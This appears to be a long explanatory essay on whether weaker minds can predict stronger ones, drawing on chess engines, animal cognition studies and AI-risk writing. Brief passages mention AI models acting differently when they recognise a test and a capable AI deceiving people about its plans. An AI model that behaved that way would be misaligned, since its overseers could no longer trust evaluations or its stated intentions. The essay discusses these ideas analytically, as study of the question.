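Even a perfect copy shows only how the target would respond to the inputs the copy is given. Suppose someone had an exact copy of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The copy could give Deep Blue's next move in the current position, but Deep Blue's later moves would depend on Kasparov's replies. If he had about 30 legal replies each time, the predictor would have to run the copy on about 27,000 lines of play to cover his next three. The predictor could narrow these down only by predicting Kasparov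 as well.

A person's inputs include tomorrow's weather, news and phone calls. A predictor who tries to simulate these must also simulate other people, and then the people they talk to. Artificial test inputs may also be misleading, because some AI models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

A copy that runs no faster than the target also has to receive the input earlier. An engineer can try a question on a copy of a program on Monday and ask the original the same question on Tuesday, but not if the question first comes up on Tuesday.

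Deep Blue also shows that a copy can be too slow to be useful. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported that it searched close to 200 million positions a second in quiet positions, which comes to 36 billion positions at about three minutes a move. A person doing the same search by hand at one position a second, without sleeping, would need about 1,140 years to find a single move. The designers gave an average of 126 million positions a second for the longer searches in the 1997 match, which would reduce the time to about 720 years.

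After all that work, the person would have a move and a score but no usable explanation. The 36 billion positions would contain the full reason for the move, but not as a simple statement such as "the knight is heading for a better square." If someone then moved one pawn, the person would have to start again. A fast copy is much more useful here because a researcher can reset it, change one thing and run it again as often as necessary, which nobody can do with a living person. Such experiments may lead to an explanation, but someone still has to work it out from the results.

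### Could the simulation be a person?

Aaronson argued that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of someone's actions from a second copy of that person. He applied this to Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking the closed box alone and taking both boxes. A player could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. Aaronson reasoned that a reliable predictor would therefore need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the player. He thought this could justify taking only the closed box, because the player can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts money in the closed box.

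The reasoning holds for a predictor that has to be right whatever method the player uses to decide. It is less convincing for ordinary players, most of whom don't base their choice on the spelling of a friend's name. A predictor could do well by asking them what they think of Newcomb's problem.

If a predictor does need a full simulation, running it may create someone who can think and suffer, and stopping it may end a life. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky asked for a test to prevent this. The test could mistake a harmless model for a person, but it must never classify a person as safe. It wouldn't require a full theory of consciousness, since it would only have to recognise some useful models as safe.

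Cannell imagined trying out millions of comments on a simulated Hollerith, which might mean creating millions of short lives. Checking a simulation could have the same effect. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky warned that an AI might run millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each to make sure they behaved correctly. He preferred to check single neurons and small pieces of brain tissue, hoping that a whole brain built from accurate parts would also be accurate.

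Others deny that a simulation can experience anything, as one commenter did under *Dreams of AIXI*. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that simulated thinking is no more real than a simulated rainstorm, which gets nobody wet. If he is right, a predictor can run and delete any number of simulated people without harming them. The usual reply is that simulating some processes also carries them out. A simulated calculator really does add, and experience may be more like adding than like rain. Accurate predictions can't show which side is right, because an exact simulation of a person would claim to be conscious whether or not it was.

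## How well can a simpler species predict human behaviour?

People who doubt that a lesser mind could predict a greater one often compare a human facing a far more capable mind to an ant, a dog or a chimpanzee facing a human. The choice of animal matters a good deal, because an ant on a kitchen floor probably can't tell a person from any other moving object, while a dog often knows that its owner is about to take it for a walk.

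Several writers have compared people facing more intelligent machines to animals facing people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that machines more intelligent than humans would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals, and he expected existing models of the world to fail at that point. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell observes that gorillas now depend on what humans decide, and asks whether people could keep control of more intelligent machines. Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, discusses the reply that people don't trade with ants, which some give to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them.

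One of these conclusions can be true when the other is false. A gorilla has no say in whether a government protects its forest, but it may be able to predict quite well what a ranger will do if the same one walks past every morning.

### Three ways to predict a mind

Philosophers disagree about how people predict one another. In the 1980s, Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed the simulation theory, under which a predictor imagines being in the other person's situation, uses her own mind to work out what she would do, and expects the other person to do the same. Goldman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told volunteers about two men who reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. One man's flight left on time, while the other's was delayed and left five minutes ago. 96% of the volunteers said the man who had missed his flight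 by five minutes would be more upset. Goldman doubted that they knew a general law about missed flights, and thought they had more likely imagined themselves in each man's place.

Using one's own mind as a stand-in for the target's is the closest that everyday prediction comes to running a copy. It works well when the two minds are alike, but it fails when the target has concepts that the predictor lacks. A dog can't imagine believing that interest rates are about to rise, so it can't use this method to predict that a person with that belief will choose a fixed-rate mortgage. Even if someone could give the dog that belief, it would still lack the reasoning that leads a person from the belief to the mortgage.

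A predictor can also rely on learned generalisations, like the villager who knows when the birds migrate. A dog that has seen its owner pick up the lead before a hundred walks expects a walk the next time she does. It doesn't have to imagine anything about her mind, but it may be wrong if she picked it up to throw it away.

Daniel Dennett described another method, which he called the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that the target is rational, then works out what it probably wants and, from what it has had a chance to learn, what it probably believes. The predictor then expects the target to do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

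Dennett illustrated this with a Martian who can predict people only by calculating the movements of their particles. The Martian and a human watch a woman answer the telephone. She asks her husband whether he is bringing the boss home to dinner, and tells him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same prediction, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

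The human can predict what the husband will do without a copy of him or any idea of how his brain works, but she needs to know what dinner, a boss and wine are, and what someone who wanted to please his boss would do. A lack of concepts therefore limits this method too, though the predictor needs only the concepts relevant to the action. For example, a weak chess player can still expect a strong program to try to win.

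### Great apes and false beliefs

Experiments on animals often use a person who is mistaken about something, because an animal that assumes people act on the facts will predict the wrong action. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded where they looked.

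In the main video, a man watches someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. After the man leaves, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs off. The man comes back with a stick and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks. An ape that expects him to act on his false belief should look first at the haystack where he last saw King Kong. Each ape had already watched two scenes in which the man saw where King Kong hid and hit the correct haystack, but no ape ever saw what he did when he was mistaken.

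Of 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of those looked first at the right one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. In another experiment, the man reached towards two boxes for a stone that King Kong had stolen. Of 30 apes, 22 looked at a box, and 17 of those looked first at the right one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. Across both experiments, 37 of 52 first looks were correct, or 71%.

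An ape might do well by always looking at the last place the thing was hidden. To check this, the researchers showed about half the apes another version, in which the man stays until he has seen King Kong move to the second haystack. That rule gives the right answer in this version and the wrong one in the version described above. The apes chose correctly in 18 of 24 cases when the rule worked and in 19 of 28 when it didn't, so they probably weren't using it.

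Krupenye and colleagues conceded that the apes might instead have followed the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. An ape could use this rule without knowing what a belief is. The difference matters for whether apes understand minds, but much less for whether they can predict people, because with either method the ape expects the man to attack an empty haystack.

The evidence that apes do so is weaker than the 2016 result suggests. Krupenye and colleagues repeated the haystack experiment with the same apes and got 19 correct first looks and 12 wrong ones, which could easily be luck. The result was statistically significant only when they combined it with the original data. They also tried a video in which King Kong did the searching, but 28 of 41 apes, presumably watching King Kong instead, looked at neither hiding place.

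*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which success would be harder to explain by the simple search rule. Some of the 47 apes were introduced to an opaque cloth barrier, and others to one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through close up. All the apes then watched a man go behind such a barrier while King Kong took the object away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque had reason to think the man was mistaken about where the object was. In that group, just seven of the 13 apes that looked at a box looked first at the one where he would expect to find the object. The group did spend longer looking at that box than at the other, while the see-through group showed no clear preference. The researchers had planned to use both measures, but using two makes a positive result by chance more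 likely.

Members of the original team ran both of these follow-ups. Results from the method have also been hard to replicate in people. It comes from a 2007 experiment with toddlers, which Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated with 160 two-year-olds and the help of two of the 2007 researchers in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the action at all. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* reports that the only version that replicates reliably in people is the one in which looking at the last hiding place gives the right answer. The apes did well in both versions, which supports the ape result, but the samples were small.

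Other experiments measure what apes do instead of where they look. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found that apes given a chance to help a person responded differently when that person had a false belief. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a simpler test of whether chimpanzees understand a person's immediate goal. A man sitting by a bucket of food stood up and turned towards a second bucket, and the chimpanzees ran there ahead of him. But if a call had just come from a walkie-talkie in that direction, or someone had thrown him a clipboard that fell short, they stayed where they were for longer. His movements were the same in each case, so the chimpanzees must have used what had happened just before.

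### What bonobos expect a person to know

In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos, Kanzi, Nyota and Teco. While the bonobo watched, one experimenter hid food under one of three cups. A second experimenter, the bonobo's partner, sat behind a barrier that either had a window or blocked his view. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the partner waited ten seconds, wondering aloud where the food was. The bonobo could get the food if the partner found it. In practice trials, the bonobos had seen that a partner who watched the hiding always turned over the right cup.

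Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. When the partner hadn't seen the food hidden, the odds that the bonobos would point to it were about three and a half times as high, and they pointed sooner. With only three animals, one can strongly affect the overall result. The primatologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two of three bonobos" had communicated more with the ignorant partner.

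The bonobos may not have known that their partner was ignorant. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window, close to the key. The prisoner would bang on the window and point without knowing what the stranger knew. A bonobo with no expectations about its partner would have the same reason to point. Royka and Santos would be more convinced that bonobos recognise ignorance if the animals were surprised when an ignorant person picked the right one of 50 hiding places on the first try. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agreed that their experiment alone couldn't rule out the possibility that the bonobos pointed without recognising ignorance.

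Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests that the bonobos simply learned when pointing brought rewards. Without help, a partner who didn't know where the food was would find it only about a third of the time. If the bonobos were learning this during the experiment, they should have pointed more in trials with an ignorant partner as it went on, but Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning. Tauzin also thinks the bonobos might have learned from earlier dealings with people that pointing brings rewards, and this evidence doesn't rule that out.

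Royka and Santos accept that the bonobos expected a partner who had seen the food to choose the right cup. It is still unclear whether the bonobos expected anything in particular from a partner who hadn't seen it.

### Dogs and elephants

The ManyDogs project tested whether dogs follow human pointing, on a much larger scale than the ape experiments. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of 704 dogs at 20 sites in eight countries, with complete results for 455. An experimenter placed a cup on each side of her, one with food under it, and pointed briefly at the one with food. In half of the 16 trials, she looked at the dog and called its name before pointing. In the others, she looked at the floor and cleared her throat first. If dogs understand pointing as a message, they should follow it more often when the experimenter is clearly addressing them.

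The project's main report, published in 2023, found that the dogs did better than chance, and about equally well, in both conditions. *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* found that dogs chose correctly 76% of the time in Germany, 70% in Mongolia, 67% in Madagascar and 59% in Vanuatu, where the result wasn't clearly better than guessing.

It is hard to say how much prediction this involves. A dog can use a person's gesture to find the cup with food without expecting the person to do anything further. *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* discusses evidence that dogs may treat pointing as an order to go somewhere, although in one study they ignored the gesture when they had better information. Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025) still call the question controversial in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential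 communication*.

But the dog results suggest that more intelligent animals don't always read people better. Espinosa and colleagues note that dogs seem to follow human pointing more accurately and flexibly than other species, including chimpanzees. People have bred dogs to live with them, and most pet dogs watch people all day. A history of living with people may therefore matter more than being close to them in intelligence.

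Elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park have had to learn which people are dangerous. Maasai herders come into conflict with them much more often than Kamba farmers do. McComb, Shannon and colleagues (2014), in *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues*, played recorded voices to wild elephants there. According to a summary in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) recognise human visual attention*, the elephants reacted more defensively to the voices of Maasai men than to those of Kamba men, Maasai women or Maasai boys. In another study, they showed more fear of clothes worn by a Maasai person than of clothes worn by a Kamba person.

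An elephant's prediction on hearing a Maasai man is closer to an outcome prediction than to an exact one. The elephant doesn't know whether he will throw a spear, set a dog on it or walk past, but it expects that meeting him could end badly, which is enough for it to bunch together with its group or leave. The prediction is based on experience, which elephants may share within the group, and it can go out of date. In National Geographic's *Elephants hear age, gender, ethnicity in human voices*, McComb says that elephants can't adapt fast enough when people do something dramatically different, such as starting to use automatic weapons.

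### What animals miss

The animals in these experiments predicted what a person would do in the next few seconds, or which kinds of people were dangerous. Pets and livestock also learn daily routines. A dog may wait at the door shortly before its owner comes home, and cows gather at the gate when milking is due. All these predictions concern things that the animal can perceive and that matter to it, such as food, objects, places and threats.

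No experiment suggests that an animal can predict a vaccination campaign. A dog may recognise the road to the vet and expect an injection. It can't predict that the vet will visit 30 villages next month because of a rabies outbreak in a neighbouring district, since that requires ideas about infection, districts and dates. A dog can also predict that its owner will leave the house at eight on most mornings. But if she falls behind on her mortgage and has to sell the house, the dog can't anticipate the move before she starts packing.

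The dog correctly predicts each day that its owner will leave for work, even though it has no concept of the mortgage that is part of why she goes. A predictor can foresee the regular effects of something it doesn't understand, but it can't foresee the change when that hidden reason starts to produce a different effect. These cases can be the most important. Having predicted the owner's departure correctly on 2,000 mornings does little to help the dog when she moves to a flat that doesn't allow pets.

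Animals with no experience of people can do much worse. Charles Darwin, who visited the Falkland Islands in the 1830s, reported that the native wolves were so tame that men killed them by holding out meat in one hand with a knife ready in the other. The wolves had never had to learn that a person offering food might be dangerous, and they were extinct within about 50 years. They may be a better guide than the Amboseli elephants to a first meeting with a far more capable mind, because the elephants' caution comes from a long history of conflict.

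### Are people in the animals' position?

People can deliberately investigate what they want to predict, which is one advantage they have over an animal trying to predict a human. The researchers who tested the apes thought of rival explanations and designed new videos to rule them out. No ape has tested a person this way, and an animal mostly has to learn from whatever people happen to do in front of it.

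If the greater mind were a machine, people would probably also have built it, which would give them an advantage that dogs lack in predicting their owners. Builders can choose what a machine learns from, record everything it does, and test it on thousands of situations before relying on it. But they don't automatically understand what they have built. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, for example, couldn't derive even a small trained network's error rate from its weights.

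Language may help even more. Grace thinks people would gain from trading with ants if they could talk to them. She guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want done, or even warn them to leave the house before killing them. An AI could talk to people, so she considers the comparison with ants badly misleading.

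People could predict some of what a more capable mind would do if it told them its plans, whereas a person who plans to dig up an ants' nest on Saturday can't tell the ants. People wouldn't need to understand the mind's reasons, just as a patient can know she will be asleep during an operation without understanding anaesthetics. But they would have to trust what it said, and it could deceive them with a lie that ants wouldn't understand.

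A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computer program, so people could work through the thoughts of any mind that is a program, however capable. A chimpanzee can't be taught to do this, and giving it a faster computer wouldn't help. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. On his view, another mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could use machines to make up the difference.

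But even some very simple systems can run any program, and that isn't enough to let them predict people. One example is Rule 110, a rule for updating a row of black and white cells. The ability to run any program doesn't give a predictor the target's program and internal state, or a computer fast enough to finish in time.

Deutsch's claim about understanding is harder to dismiss, because people do acquire new concepts. Most people can learn what a mortgage or a virus is, but a dog can't, however much it is taught. If a greater mind used unfamiliar concepts, people might eventually understand them. That would help them explain its past actions, but it would help them predict only the actions it took after they had learned the concepts, which could take a team of scientists 20 years.

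A chimpanzee might once have been just as confident about its advantages over an ant, because chimpanzees make tools, remember who helped them and learn from their mothers. It might have wrongly concluded that no creature could ever be as far above chimpanzees as they were above ants. It couldn't have named language or mathematics as what it had overlooked, because it had no concept of either.

The chimpanzee's mistake is a good reason not to trust a list of human advantages too far, but it doesn't show that those advantages are useless for predicting a greater mind. They differ in kind from the chimpanzee's. Its tools and good memory give it no way to follow a human's reasoning, whereas people can write down a program they don't understand and run it, or ask someone to explain a concept they lack. Still, the chimpanzee's case suggests that a greater mind might have abilities for which people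 have no name, and that people might not notice they were missing anything.

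## Why can a weaker player predict a stronger one's win but not its moves?

Vernor Vinge first ran into the difficulty of predicting a greater mind while writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that gains enormous intelligence through a link to a computer. He thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first human to gain intelligence this way, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

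The rule that a character can't be smarter than its author is now named after Vinge. Novelists can partly get round it. A crime writer can choose the murderer first, plant the clues afterwards, and spend a month on a deduction that her detective makes in seconds, but she still has to find the deduction herself.

In October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same idea to prediction in two essays that used chess as their main example. Someone playing a much stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's next move but can be almost sure of losing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the point again in 2025 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any person, but could easily predict who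 would win.

### Predicting a move and playing it

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped set up, argues that an amateur can't always predict Deep Blue's moves. If he could, he could play whatever move Deep Blue would make in his position, and he would then play at least as well as Deep Blue, which he doesn't. For the same reason, an engineer who writes a program that plays better than she does can't always foresee its moves unaided.

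The principle applies only in rich domains, meaning those that are too large to search fully and where better strategies keep turning up. The hard part must also be choosing the action rather than carrying it out. The principle doesn't apply to weightlifting, for example, because a spectator who can't lift the bar can still predict exactly what a champion will do with it.

The predictor must also work without a machine and in time for the game. With no time limit, as a reader of the Arbital article pointed out, a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper, though each move would take centuries.

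A player as strong as Deep Blue might still fail to predict its moves, because two equally strong players often choose different moves in the same position. A grandmaster can't predict a beginner's next blunder either. Failing to predict someone's moves is therefore weak evidence that they are the better player.

### How the outcome can be the safer prediction

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change these guesses, but it does change the result he expects when the two play each other.

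His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city. He doesn't need to know the streets, or even where the journey starts. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, which also starts from what the target wants and believes.

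The passenger can predict only where the journey ends, whereas a shortcut such as the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n gives the total after any number of steps.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being confident of their outcome. It seems paradoxical in chess because the moves determine the result. If the weaker player is unsure of every move, his confidence in the result must come from something other than predicting the moves.

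A small example shows where it comes from. Suppose the stronger player has four possible moves, of which exactly one wins, and the weaker player has no idea which. He gives each move a probability of 25%. To find the probability that the stronger player wins, he multiplies the probability of each move by the probability of a win given that the player chose that move, and then adds the four results:

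P(win) = Σ P(move) × P(win | the player chose that move).

He expects the stronger player to find the winning move, so whichever of the four moves the stronger player chooses is almost certainly the winning one. The second factor is therefore close to 1 for every move, and so is the total. If someone instead picks one of the four moves by rolling a die, the weaker player again gives each move 25%, but the choice is no evidence of which move wins. The second factor is then 1/4 for every move, and so is the total. In a game with five such decisions, the stronger player still wins nearly always, while someone rolling a die wins about once in 1,024 games.

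The weaker player makes the same forecast of the moves in both cases, so his forecast of the result can't come from the moves alone. It also depends on what he would learn from seeing each move. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess settle the value of every move, but nobody can work out all the consequences. So when a better player makes a surprising move, the weaker one learns something about those consequences.

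### The randomised player

Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October 2008) makes the same point with an imaginary machine. Before each move in a game, Yudkowsky writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to play each legal move. A computer then picks a move at random with those probabilities. If he gives a knight move 30%, the computer plays it 30% of the time.

Yudkowsky's forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning that moves he gives a 5% chance are played about 5% of the time. Calibration doesn't require skill at chess. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and someone who gives each a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them will be played. By construction, Yudkowsky's forecast for the next move is the same whether Kasparov or the computer is about to play. Yet he would expect to lose to Kasparov, while the computer would be a much easier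 opponent.

Suppose that in every position Yudkowsky assigns a 3% probability to some move that looks terrible to him. Over 40 moves, the computer has about a 70% chance of playing at least one such move. If Yudkowsky's forecasts are calibrated, Kasparov plays such moves about as often. But Kasparov plays one because he has seen something that makes it good, while the computer picks it at random. A surprising move should therefore make Yudkowsky more confident that he will lose to Kasparov, and less confident that he will lose to the computer.

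Unpredictable moves alone don't show that a player is strong. An opponent who moves at random is even harder to predict than Kasparov, and almost anyone who knows the rules can expect to beat such a player. To predict a loss, the weaker player must already have some reason to think the opponent is strong, such as a rating or a record of past wins.

The randomised player gets stronger as the forecasts get sharper. Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves would produce a very good player, since he would put nearly all the probability on good moves. Perfect forecasts would produce a player identical to the target. Yudkowsky's machine plays worse than Kasparov because of what Yudkowsky doesn't know about chess, and calibration alone can't make up for that.

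*Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes someone timing each runner in a race with a watch drawn at random from a set of 50, all of them stopped. If the times shown on the watches have the same spread as the runners' real times, the measurements match the real results for the group as a whole, and may do so again with the next day's runners. But they are useless for timing any one runner, just as assigning a 5% probability to each of 20 moves is useless for predicting the next move.

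### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument about moves into a short proof about superintelligence. By unpredictability he means that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict such a system's specific actions, even knowing its goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
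2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The contradiction refutes only the supposition in the first step. If that supposition is that a person can predict every decision, the person might still predict most of them. Foreseeing 39 of a chess program's 40 moves would not create a contradiction, because the program could win with the remaining move. Yampolskiy accepts this and says his result doesn't rule out predicting better than chance.

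The second step assumes that whoever can predict a decision can also make it in time. Someone who takes a year to work out a program's move, and finishes before the program plays it, has predicted the move but couldn't have found it during a two-hour game. Extra time might not help much in practice. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters agree on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. That seems a reasonable guess about who is stronger, but nobody has tried it, and careful players with a day for each move might get quite a few draws.

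The weakest step in the argument is the one from making the same decisions to being equally intelligent. A pupil with the answer sheet can give the same answers as the professor who wrote it. If a superintelligence announced its next ten decisions and kept to them, a person could predict and copy all ten without becoming any smarter.

In easy domains, a weaker mind can sometimes predict a stronger one's exact move even without an answer sheet. In tic-tac-toe, if X has two in a row and the third square is empty, a perfect player with O will block unless O can win at once. A child can predict this move and would make it too, without being as smart as a superintelligence playing O. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can likewise predict the move of a player who is in check and has only one legal reply.

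Yampolskiy could answer that his proof covers all of a superintelligence's decisions in every domain. But then it shows at most that a person working unaided will fail to predict some decision somewhere. That is true, but we can infer very little from it about any particular decision. Arbital's version is better because it is limited to domains where perfect play is unattainable.

But solving a game doesn't make every move predictable. Tic-tac-toe is a draw from any of the nine opening squares if both sides play perfectly, so even someone who has solved the game can't tell which square a perfect player will choose first.

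Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the target. In chess, however, surprise has a limit. Information theorists measure how surprising an event is by the logarithm of one over its probability. If a predictor gives each of 30 legal moves an equal probability, any move has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub> 30, or about 4.9 bits, no matter how strong the opponent is.

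No such ceiling exists when the target has options the predictor hasn't thought of. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when a person can't hold its possible strategies in mind. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable within the game but not in the wider world, where the novice can be sure it won't knock the board over.

### Do intelligence and predictability trade off?

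In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the broader claim that the more intelligent a system is, the harder it must be to predict. They suggest that a system isn't so intelligent after all if a less intelligent one could easily predict it.

Greater skill makes a player more predictable when the predictor can also see the best move, and less predictable when only the player can see it. In chess, a master will nearly always take a queen that can be captured safely, while a beginner may not notice it. A perfect tic-tac-toe player blocks every threat, while a four-year-old blocks some of them.

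A less capable system can also be hard to predict. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital article's argument that, in a rich domain, a program that is worse than people overall might still surprise them by searching among strategies they find hard to think about.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support their claim with an argument about deliberation, by which they mean weighing reasons before deciding. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation with certainty before it deliberates. If there were a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether the system would do anything harmful, an intelligent enough system could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. That would contradict their assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure exists.

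The assumption is plausible for exact results but much less plausible for properties of those results. A woman choosing between two routes to the airport doesn't yet know which she will take, but she knows it will lead to the airport. If a procedure told her this in advance, she would still have to choose a route. Avoiding harm is also a property of a decision, so the argument would have to show that no one can predict whether a system will avoid harm without first predicting exactly what it will do.

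They also require the procedure to be simpler than the system, because otherwise the system might not be able to run it. They accept that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain could, in principle, predict whether that person would choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, though this would take far more computation than the person needs to decide. So their argument doesn't rule out a predictor that is slow, complicated and separate from its target.

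Their reply to the chess example is stronger. The example might suggest that a predictor needs to know only that each move will bring a program closer to winning, not what the moves are. They agree that a predictor doesn't need every output, but ask how anyone would know the goal. In their example, people train a robot to find a red square in a maze. The robot may have learned to find the square or to like red, in which case it might start painting the floor red once it has paint. A chess player already knows the program's goal, because the rules define winning and the programmers built the program to win. Without that knowledge, confidence in the program's skill would not help predict the outcome.

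### The odds of predicting a whole game

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has measured how often strong players choose the move that a chess engine (the part of a chess program that evaluates positions) lists first. For *Four Data Science Curveballs* (2016), he used engines to analyse millions of positions from human games.

This is a fair indication of how well people could predict the engine. As Yudkowsky noted, someone guessing a stronger player's move can do little more than look for the best move, which players already try to do in their own games. A player who had studied the engine's habits might predict it somewhat better.

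The rate depends heavily on the position. As engines search deeper, the value they assign to a move changes, and Regan calls a rise in that value an upward swing. Players rated above 2700, who are among the best in the world, found the best move about 70% of the time when its swing was small, meaning it looked good more or less from the start, but only 30% of the time when its swing was large. Engines beat these players partly by finding large-swing moves, whose merit shows up only in a deep search.

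Suppose a strong player names the engine's move 55% of the time, a round figure between these two. In a game where the engine makes 40 moves, the player would get about 22 right. If the guesses were independent, the chance of getting all 40 right would be 0.55<sup>40</sup>, or about 4 in 100 billion. At 70% accuracy, it would still be only about 6 in 10 million. To predict a whole game half the time, the player would need about 98.3% accuracy on each move.

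The guesses aren't independent, and Regan's model adjusts for the connection between consecutive turns. Some games are full of forced moves, which makes a perfect prediction more likely than calculated. A mixture of easy and hard moves within one game makes it less likely. If the player has a 70% chance of guessing each of 25 moves and a 30% chance for each of the other 15, the average is still 55%, but the chance of getting all 40 right falls to about 2 in a trillion.

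The result is far easier to predict. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>).

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99 points per game. Regan rates an adult beginner at about 600, a club player at 1400, a master at 2200, a human champion at 2800 and a computer at 3200 or more. A club player can therefore expect about one point from a hundred games against a master, perhaps from two draws. He can be nearly certain that he will lose any given game, even though he couldn't predict the moves.

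The outcome is safer to predict than the moves only when one player is much stronger. A champion playing a computer rated 3200 has an expected score of about 0.09, so we should expect an occasional draw or win. When two players have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5, and a forced recapture is much easier to predict than the winner.

Exact matches also depend on details that have nothing to do with good chess. In 8% to 10% of positions, the engine gives its two best moves exactly the same value, so predicting its exact choice means guessing which it will list first. When people played one of the two, they picked the first-listed move 57% to 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. Regan traced this to the way engines sort their moves. A move keeps its place in the list unless another becomes strictly better, so the first of two equal moves has usually scored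 higher at shallower search depths, and it tends to look better to people too.

The match rate also depended on the engine's settings. Human players matched the engine 2 to 3 percentage points more often when it looked for a single best move than when it ranked several. Letting it keep stored results from one turn to the next changed the rate by about another third of a percentage point.

Regan's work is best known for its use against cheats, which relies on the same reasoning as Vinge's principle. An unaided person can't match an engine's choices too often, so a player who does is probably getting moves from an engine. To judge how often is too often, Regan needs to know what an honest player of the same strength would do. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* describes his model, which uses the engine's value for each legal move and a few numbers for the player's skill to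 calculate the probability of every move. It has no information about the pieces or the board.

Here the predictions about weaker players rely on evaluations from a much stronger one, the engine, yet they are only probabilities. When the engine rates its two best moves only a hundredth of a pawn apart, people who play one of them choose the higher-rated one just 53% to 55% of the time. The model can estimate how often a player's moves will match the engine's over many games without a copy of the player, but an individual move may be close to a coin toss.

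### A network that imitates Stockfish

A machine can guess Stockfish's choices better than a person can, without running Stockfish's search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to do this. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. The resulting 15 billion or so estimates would have taken about 24 years to make one after another.

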